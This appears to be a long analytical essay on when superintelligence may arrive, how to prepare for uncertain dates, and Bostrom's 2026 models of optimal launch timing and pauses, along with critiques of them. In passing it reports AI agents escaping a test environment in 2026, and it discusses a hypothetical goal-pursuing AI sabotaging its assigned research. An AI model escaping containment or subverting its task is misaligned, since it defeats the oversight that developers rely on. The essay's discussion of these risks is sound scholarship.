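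Forecasts of arrival itself have a worse record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes predictions by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and by Moravec, who in 1988 expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. The archive contains only failures and predictions that are still open. Even a complete collection would look one-sided, because until human-level AI exists, a dated forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early.

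The end of 2028 will bring a partial test of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 60% chance that AI will surpass every human expert by then, and Erdil gives 20%. Someone who now trusts them equally should favour Kokotajlo's view by three to one if such AI arrives in time, and Erdil's by two to one if it doesn't. A deliberate slowdown would spoil the test, because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes there won't be one.

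## Preparing when the date is unknown

Forecasts of human-level AI and its successors still range from next year to the next century, but Bostrom's practical advice doesn't depend on which is right. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that people could make the most of the time available, "be it long or short", by working on the control problem, which is how to ensure that superintelligent machines are safe and beneficial. He thought this was suitable work for some of his generation's best mathematicians. Ideally, developers could prove theorems about how a system will behave as it becomes more intelligent.

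### The argument from lead time

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People may well build superintelligence.
2. If they build it before they have solved the control problem, the result could be a disaster that nobody can put right afterwards.
3. Nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve, or how much time is left.
4. Work done now would bring a solution nearer.
5. The work costs little compared with what is at stake.

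So some people should start now. None of the premises mentions a date, because the third does the job that a date would normally do. Let L be the lead time, meaning the number of years from the start of work to a usable solution, and let D be the number of years until superintelligence arrives. People who start now are ready in time if L ≤ D. People who start s years later are ready only if L + s ≤ D. The delay therefore changes the outcome only if

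L ≤ D < L + s

If the solution takes 20 years, delaying the work by ten years does harm when superintelligence arrives between 20 and 30 years from now. If it arrives in 5 years, even work started today will finish too late, and if it arrives in 60, there is time for the work despite the delay. Someone who doesn't know how long the solution will take or when superintelligence will arrive has to allow some chance that the delay would be disastrous.

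This reasoning works for many beliefs about the date, but not all. Someone who was sure, as Bostrom was not, that superintelligence was at least two hundred years away and that the solution would take fifty years at most could safely leave the problem to a later generation.

The fifth premise is easy to accept if preparing means research, but harder if it means postponing AI and its benefits. The rest of the argument depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. People wouldn't need a solution in advance if they could correct a badly designed superintelligence after building it, and there is no point in starting early if present work can't help, even if little time is left.

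### Agar's expectation of a solution

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people will get many chances to correct their mistakes. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he accepts that nobody has solved the control problem, but compares it to making a better battery. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. City planners could reasonably count on longer ranges, because battery designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. But nobody should build a cage for a live *Tyrannosaurus* in the hope that somebody will soon invent time travel. Agar believes the control problem is like the battery, because progress in AI will produce the solution as well as the danger.

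Agar's main reason is that the ability to make plans and carry them out comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines that pursue goals in the wider world to be similarly clumsy. If a computer that was supposed to study cancer started trying to cause it instead, it might give itself away by advising people to smoke and use sunbeds. Its programmers would then correct it, much as parents correct a child, long before any machine was competent enough to resist. He also expects AI systems to restrain one another. In his view, Bostrom's stories of a superintelligence outwitting every safeguard show only that a hostile one would be hard to stop, not that people are likely to create one.

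The comparison with batteries leaves out the deadline. If a better battery comes five years late, drivers have to stop more often, but a solution to the control problem that comes after superintelligence may be useless. Batteries also improve because thousands of engineers work on them. When we expect people to solve a problem, we usually assume they will keep working on it, so the expectation can't be a reason for them to stop. Agar doesn't quite say that they should stop working. He mainly opposes delaying AI research, and he thinks it's good that some people worry about superintelligence, although he compares them to people who worry about an invasion from space. He and Bostrom could agree that somebody should start work now but disagree about how many people should do it.

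Events have partly supported Agar's view. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, when AI was still far from superintelligence, and the company paused its training in response. But correcting such systems is harder than he expected. He imagined programmers rewriting the faulty lines of code, but a neural network learns its behaviour in training and has no such lines. The many chances for correction he describes also depend on a slow takeoff. If self-improvement took AI from clumsy to superhuman within a year, developers would have time for only a few corrections.

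AI companies now have a plan that resembles Agar's argument. Once AI is good enough at research, they intend to use it to work on AI safety. The plan might work, but in his introduction to an interview with Cotra about it, Wiblin points out that no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it will redirect, and that competitive pressure may be hardest to resist just when the time comes to do so.

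### Work done too early

Toby Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early work can go to waste because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

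The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had a similar worry. The summary of his Future of Life Institute grant, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, says he didn't expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as the AI of the time. This was reasonable, since nobody had yet invented the transformer.

But Ord's worry about nearsightedness counts against only some kinds of early work. Other kinds don't require knowing what the eventual system will look like. He recommended deciding which problems to work on, improving people's skills and organisations, and recruiting more people. An hour spent on recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. Money, political influence and trained researchers are useful whatever the problem turns out to be. Some research also has to be done in order, with each step building on the last, so a large team hired at the last minute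 couldn't catch up. Ord was least certain of this last point, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would have to begin.

There may even be a reason to do specific work early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the fact that if AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on its safety, whereas if it comes soon, only people already working can help. He assumes that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total work, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one more researcher is then inversely proportional to the total. He compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

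value of S / value of L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n measures how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total amount of work it will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, although the early case was only about a fifth as likely. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, replaced the last two factors with a single factor of 3. This gave 0.66, favouring the late case by about 1.5 to 1. The estimates came from between five and eight people and differed so much that one person's figures could reverse another's conclusion. Still, they suggest that neither kind of work was vastly less valuable than the other in 2015.

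Cotton-Barratt's early period ended in 2035. AI that arrives by then may well descend from systems that researchers can already test, so the complaint that nobody knows what to prepare for is now much weaker. The complaint is still reasonable for AI that arrives in 2060, but that date also leaves more time for recruitment and training to produce results.

### Whether preparation needs prediction

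If people should start preparing under such a wide range of forecasts, forecasting might seem a waste of effort. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz took roughly this view in a paper on the social effects of nanotechnology, which Bostrom quotes in *The Future of Humanity*. They called predictability "irrelevant" and argued that preparation requires a foundation of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt.

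Bostrom replied that every item on this list depends in some way on accurate prediction. Learning from experience helps only if its lessons will still apply in the future. Watching the present helps only if it offers some clue to what will happen next, and we can't tell which institutions will prove resilient without some idea of what they will face. Agar's plan also relies on an unstated prediction, since correcting clumsy machines is useful practice only if the same corrections will work on sophisticated ones.

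Bostrom agreed that flexible plans and quick reactions are often wise, but called them "only one part of the solution", because people may be walking towards traps they can avoid only by seeing them in advance. He added that predictability is a matter of degree, and that the future is somewhat predictable if people can rule out even one scenario.

Crow and Sarewitz also wrote that preparation doesn't require accurate prediction. Bostrom's reply is a good answer to both that claim and the claim that prediction is irrelevant. But accuracy comes in degrees too, and rough probabilities are enough for many decisions.

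### How the date affects the choice of project

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 12, which is close to Ord's forecast. A 3-year project then has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and a 12-year project has a 50% chance. If the two cost the same and are worthless when late, they are equally worth doing only if the longer one would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as valuable when ready in time. The table adds two other invented forecasts.

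| Forecast | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival within 12 years | 3-year project ready | 12-year project ready | How valuable the longer project must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 2% | 15% | 98% | 85% | 1.15 times |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| Early | 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% | 4 times |

All three forecasters have reason to start preparing, but the project they should choose depends on their dates. If the longer project is three times as valuable, the first two should choose it and the third shouldn't.

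The figure of 1.8 compares projects with the same total cost, such as a large team working for 3 years and a small one working for 12. One person with 12 years could instead do four 3-year projects in a row. If the chance that human-level AI has arrived rises evenly from 10% in year 3 to 50% in year 12, the short projects have chances of about 90%, 77%, 63% and 50% of being ready in time, or 2.8 finished projects on average. The long project would have to be worth 5.6 short ones to match them. With no deadline it would have to be worth four, so the uncertain date raises the requirement by 40%.

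Unfinished work can still have some value. A half-trained researcher can do something useful, though half a book may help nobody. If either project kept a fifth of its value when AI interrupted it, the 1.8 would fall to about 1.5.

### Ord's portfolio

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term had about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one.

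Ord expects politicians to make two mistakes when experts tell them the date is uncertain. They may assume whichever credible date suits them, or wait for the uncertainty to clear, by which time only crude responses will be left. He asked Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts before it can build earthworks to divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, in case there is time to finish them.

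Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments give it far too little attention, while people who already work on AI safety may give it too much and neglect slow projects. A book, for example, needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. Ord sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive by then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who put that chance at 60%, the book would keep 40%.

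Slow projects can also grow. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord believes it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done through his own donations. But Ord chose a successful example, and many new organisations never grow, so it doesn't show what to expect from a typical slow project. More generally, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

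If human-level AI came late, the world would also be different by then. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from government. Ord therefore advises people not to compromise their principles to please whoever is in power now, and not to say things that would discredit them if AI took longer to arrive.

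In the July interview, Ord said that even a 50% loss of value hardly matters if a slow project would otherwise be ten times as valuable as a quick one (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date. He thinks people who can achieve something now should do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, as long as somebody is covering each plausible period. Someone who keeps switching between short-term and long-term projects may finish neither.

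Ord also warned that people avoid long projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives before they finish. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that the same fear would discourage people from preparing for early arrival, since it seemed unlikely then and anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it would probably look foolish afterwards. Both thought people should judge a plan by what they could have known when they made it.

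### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Some researchers think most people in the field should concentrate on the possibility that AI comes soon. *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay for people planning their careers, takes two arguments for this from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each one matters more. Those people can also aim their work better, because they probably know which companies, countries and techniques will be involved.

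The danger may also be greater if AI arrives early. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that someone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely overall may still expect much of the risk to come from unusually early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and would cause a catastrophe in 40% of those cases but in only 10% of the later ones. Early and late arrival would then each contribute 8 percentage points to the total risk, although early arrival is only a quarter as likely as late. A very pessimistic person may have reason to focus on later arrival instead, because if early arrival is almost hopeless, effort may achieve more when there is longer to prepare.

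The essay's main example is someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, but not afterwards. A planner who used only a median date, the end of 2033, would compare seven years of ordinary work with five years at 1.4 times the effect and find them equal.

The essay then replaces the median with Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Finally, it triples the weight of the years before 2029, because a person's work matters more then, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three.

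| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

On the first set of weights, working without the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to 2036. Taking the degree scores slightly more over the same period, with nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45 = 63 afterwards. On the adjusted weights, taking the degree scores about 60 and working without it about 87. The essay concludes that it is better to start work without the degree, which it compares to getting to the fire at once "with a less powerful hose".

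*Timelines to what?* says that the multipliers may be completely wrong, since they come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. But the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times its original weight. At the full multiplier of three, the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. This argues strongly against a two-year investment that adds 40%, but only weakly against Ord, who defends projects that may be worth several times as much as the alternative.

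Two months before Ord's article appeared, MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor questioned the exclusive focus on early arrival. Their Forethought paper, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), compares how much people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. With more time, people could gather more money, researchers and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which provides much of the field's support, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at those rates it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large in ten years. But governments and other funders would also have longer to take up the problem, which would leave less for the community to add.

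MacAskill and Taylor think different people should plan for different dates. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to prevent an AI takeover can probably achieve the most if automation comes within a few years. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, and because a slower transition might let them hire AI researchers in large numbers. People who want to improve what happens after humanity avoids a takeover should tentatively plan for automation more than ten years away. The advice rests partly on MacAskill and Taylor's rough estimates of how good the future would be after each date, and they say they could easily have given different estimates on another day.

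Delaney finds the reasons for acting on early dates slightly stronger. One is that people can switch from short plans to long ones more easily than the reverse, although nobody can build a community at the last minute. He suggests planning around the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Ord's figures that is about 2033, five years before Ord's median. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and agrees with Ord that people should specialise.

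The remaining disagreement is largely about how other people are dividing their effort between early and late dates. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, work on early arrival is valuable partly because few people do it, so its value falls as more people join. Ord suspects that the safety community already leans too far towards early dates, but says he can't be sure without knowing its full range of work. *Timelines to what?* suggests that the present balance may be about right, and Delaney would like somebody to measure it. The forecasts of November 2026 are a reason to move effort towards early dates, but a weaker one if many others have already done so.

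### Which preparations pay at which dates

The table below draws on suggestions by Ord, Delaney and MacAskill and Taylor.

| Preparation | When it pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work with the American government | Almost any date | Officials can use it soon or build on it later |
| Safety research on current AI systems | Almost any date | It helps directly if AI comes soon and trains researchers if it doesn't |
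| Deciding which problems matter most | Almost any date | It improves all the work that follows |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Mainly within a few years | Better techniques may replace them |
| Policy work inside today's leading AI companies | Mainly within a few years | Other companies or governments may lead later |
| Books, doctorates and new research fields | After about five years or more | They take years to finish and have an effect |
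| Outreach to students and support for junior politicians | Mainly from about 2035 | People need time to reach influential positions |
| An AI safety community in China | Mainly from about 2035 | It takes a long time to build, and China is more likely to lead by then |
| A European or international AI project | After about ten years | Nobody could build one in two |

"Almost any date" doesn't include next month, because hardly anything new would be ready by then. Someone with no view about the date could reasonably choose from the first three rows. But if everyone did that and human-level AI took twenty years to arrive, nobody would have started the work that needs that long.

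## When an earlier or later date is better

People can prepare for superintelligence without knowing when it will come, but anyone who can speed it up or slow it down has to decide which would be better. Bostrom seems to have given both answers. In 2003 he argued that a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of millions of years. In 2026 he calculated that people now alive would often do best if superintelligence came within a few years, even at a considerable risk that it killed them all.

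### Why safety can outweigh millions of years

In his 2003 paper for the journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom begins by arguing for speed. He imagines humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. If they lived for about a century each, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers ran the minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste.

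Someone who wants there to be as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years, each as good as the next, and let S be humanity's chance of surviving to enjoy it. Waiting d years shortens that future by d but raises the chance of survival by Δ. The wait is worthwhile if

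(S + Δ) × (1 billion − d) > S × 1 billion

If waiting raises S from 99% to 100%, d can be up to 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. If it raises S from 50% to 51%, d can be nearly 20 million years, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a twenty-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by two millionths of a percentage point. He therefore advised utilitarians to concentrate on minimising existential risk.

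The argument depends on the impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as existing ones. It also assumes that welfare adds up, so that a trillion good lives are worth far more than a billion, and that benefits that come sooner deserve little or no extra weight. Bostrom thought his argument could accommodate some discounting of the future, but it fails at ordinary discount rates. At 3% a year, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of only eight months.

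The inequality also doesn't show whether waiting makes anyone safer. If a delay would mainly give people more time to fight a nuclear war or release an engineered plague, the same reasoning favours developing AI sooner. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) treated the pace of development as a matter of advantages and disadvantages.

### People now alive

The *Utilitas* paper already says that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity spread through space, extinction would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

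However, Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to say there was less than about a 1% chance that some living people would survive that long, with the help of anti-ageing medicine or after a singularity. They might then live for an enormously long time, but they could miss that future if humanity dies out or if they die of old age first. Bostrom wrote that someone who cares about them should therefore emphasise speed and balance it against safety, but he didn't say how to strike the balance.

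In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but the patient will die of the disease without it, and success would bring many more years of better health. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it.

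His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

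(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that Bostrom has put the possible life expectancy at 1,200 to 1,400 years, and that the estimate remains theoretical. It is an estimate of how long people would live if they stopped ageing and kept the accident and illness rates of the young, not evidence that anybody can stop ageing.

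The general version of the model is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in several cases, calculated from Bostrom's formulas.

| Life after a successful launch | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality | None | 97% |
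| 1,400 years, twice as good | None | 99% |
| 60 years, same quality | None | 33% |
| 60 years, twice as good | None | 67% |
| 1,400 years, same quality | 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 3% a year | 72% |

Accepting a 97% risk of death makes sense only for someone who cares as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years about as much as 18. The possible gain is then less than a doubling, which is too little to justify that risk.

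### How long to wait for more safety

In reality, people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Let R₀ be the risk of catastrophe if they launched now, and let s be the rate at which safety work reduces it. (If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year, s is about 0.105.) Without discounting, the wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/s) × ln[R₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

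If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch immediately.

The formula comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. They gain from the fall in the risk of catastrophe, but some die during the wait, 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. Only those who would have survived the launch lose the prize by dying before it, so at a 20% risk the loss is 2.5% × 0.8 = 2% a year. The year of life spent waiting offsets 0.07% of this, because it is worth one part in 1,400 of the prize. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it starts out falling just fast enough, and the best wait is eight months.

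The next table shows the best waiting time in several cases, again calculated from Bostrom's formulas. Each column after the third keeps the previous column's assumptions and adds another.

| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life twice as good afterwards | With risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
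| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

In the rows that start at 50%, the longest waits for people who care only about life-years come when safety progress is moderately fast. If progress is very slow, they shouldn't wait at all, because too many of them would die while waiting for too little extra safety. If it is very fast, a short wait gives them most of the safety they can get.

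Discounting favours waiting in these cases because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that make an early launch attractive. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since every year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But with 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life afterwards wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%. Above that level, waiting improves people's chance of reaching the good life.

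Risk aversion means that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. At the level of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics research, a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning. Accounting for risk aversion lengthens most of the waits in the table, though seldom by more than a couple of years.

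The death rate in the model matters at least as much as these refinements. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant risk of 2.5% a year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people die old, so far fewer of those now alive will die in the next few years than the model implies. If we use 0.76%, the eight-month wait in the second row becomes about eleven years. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

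### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, people could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time until AGI is ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. The first part is hard to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. The company or government in charge may be able to choose whether to pause.

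A year of pause once AGI exists probably also improves safety more than a year of delay before it. Researchers can then test the actual system, restrain it, adjust it and use its abilities in their own research, whereas before AGI they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally a long period of little improvement.

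In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at yearly rates of 70%, 25%, 5% and 2% in these stages. If the first stage lasts six months, the second lasts a year, the discount rate is 3%, and life is twice as good after the launch, the best pauses are as follows.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 months | 3% |
| 20% | 6 months | 11% |
| 50% | 18 months | 21% |
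| 95% | 2.4 years | 37% |

Short pauses are usually best because most of the safety gains come early, while people go on dying at the same rate. In the last row, launching is best under the model even though it has more than a one in three chance of killing everyone, because by then another year of work would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points.

If decision-makers can also speed up the first part, Bostrom finds that they often should, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on that rapid progress, which nobody has yet observed. If people learned little from having the finished system, they would have less reason to hurry towards it. Hurrying could also leave less time for early safety research to reduce the starting risk.

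Using tests to decide when to launch could work better than a pause of fixed length. Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test, the decision-maker's average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. Testing helps only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

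Changes in ordinary mortality would also change the best date. AI that wasn't yet fully general might help someone make biological weapons or start a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. A treatment for ageing would make waiting safer. If everyone expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% in five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years does now, and could allow 50 years of safety research.

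### People who would choose different dates

The best launch date for a person depends on how likely they are to die soon, so it can differ from the best date for the average person. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying in any given year gains from an immediate launch as long as that risk starts below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old is already as safe from death as Bostrom expects people to be after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, and a premature launch could kill her.

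Bostrom thinks poor and sick people also have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, would probably favour an earlier date. He considers the objection that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. He answers that people say this because old age now often brings pain, loneliness and lost abilities, which the new medicine would remove. Even today, old people value the time they have left: when researchers asked hospital patients over 80 how much of a final year they would trade to spend the rest of it in excellent health, more than two-thirds offered a month or less.

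Many old people would nevertheless prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living relatives, but it leaves out unborn great-grandchildren, whom some people also care about.

### How a pause could go wrong

Nobody can just set the date, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Regulation may create paperwork without reducing the danger. Development may move to military projects or to less cooperative countries. Unused computing power may also build up during the pause, a danger Ord recognises too.

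Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That is also its weakness, because he thought leads in early 2026 were only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but officials might keep it in place too long or exempt the armed forces. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would close those gaps but carry a greater risk of never ending. He sees more promise in limited agreements. For example, the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

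Bostrom gives a psychological reason why a temporary pause could become permanent. A swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Similarly, decision-makers who always prefer to launch a little later may never launch at all. They will also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they have time to wait. By the time they grow old, a younger group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single company or international body controlled the decision.

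wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, offers an economic reason. Investment has driven AI's recent progress and depends on the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably scare investors away and bring on an "AI winter". Only the slow improvement of computer chips would then carry AI forward. The argument is stronger against a long halt in development than against the pause Bostrom recommends, which would come when investors already had a finished AGI to sell. Even a long winter would end eventually if chips kept improving, although many of the people now alive would be dead by then.

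### Objections to the 2026 paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, says that Bostrom has influenced his thinking on AI as much as almost anyone, but Bostrom's paper shocked him. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom has only worked out what follows from a person-affecting view. Haggstrom thinks a researcher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, particularly if people might act on it before he publishes the other.

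Bostrom acknowledged in the paper that he was leaving the impersonal view for future work, and that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. When readers raised similar complaints online, he replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that philosophers can make progress by examining one part at a time. He pointed out that several of his earlier papers had examined the impersonal view in the same way. He had planned to include that view in this paper as well, but the paper was already long, and he admitted that the sequel might never appear.

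This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it works less well for some of the paper's more confident sentences. One of them, for example, calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "for people now alive". A reader who sees such a sentence on its own will take it as an overall judgment.

Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that an average person, asked what risk of extinction in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would reject the whole idea. He offers no survey to support this, but many people do care whether humanity continues, and some don't want to live for a thousand years. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

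The surgery comparison strengthens this objection. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life isn't allowed to perform it if the patient refuses. Bostrom's model can show that a launch would benefit people on average, but it can't show that a company has the right to decide for them. A consent requirement would probably delay superintelligence, since persuading billions of people takes time. The delay might not be long if most people came to share Bostrom's estimate of the benefits.

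Other readers thought the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one claimed that a million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. But the formula gives nearly the same threshold for any longer life. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once it is below 18.6% for a life of 1,400 years, and below 19.2% for an endless one. The result would change more if superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, because the eight-month wait would then become eleven years.

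Critics also pointed out that the model has only two outcomes, success and death, although a superintelligence might keep people alive in misery or help a few powerful people oppress everyone else. Suppose such a life would be as bad as life after success would be good. Launching would then beat never launching only if success were at least three percentage points more likely than misery, however small the chance of extinction. The 97% figure therefore gives little guidance to someone who fears lasting tyranny more than extinction.

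Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would be just about acceptable under the simple model. Most people would find that monstrous, even though each person's chances are the same as in the original gamble. The objection shows that adding up years of life is an incomplete guide to what may be done to a population, but it doesn't show that an individual would be wrong to take the gamble.

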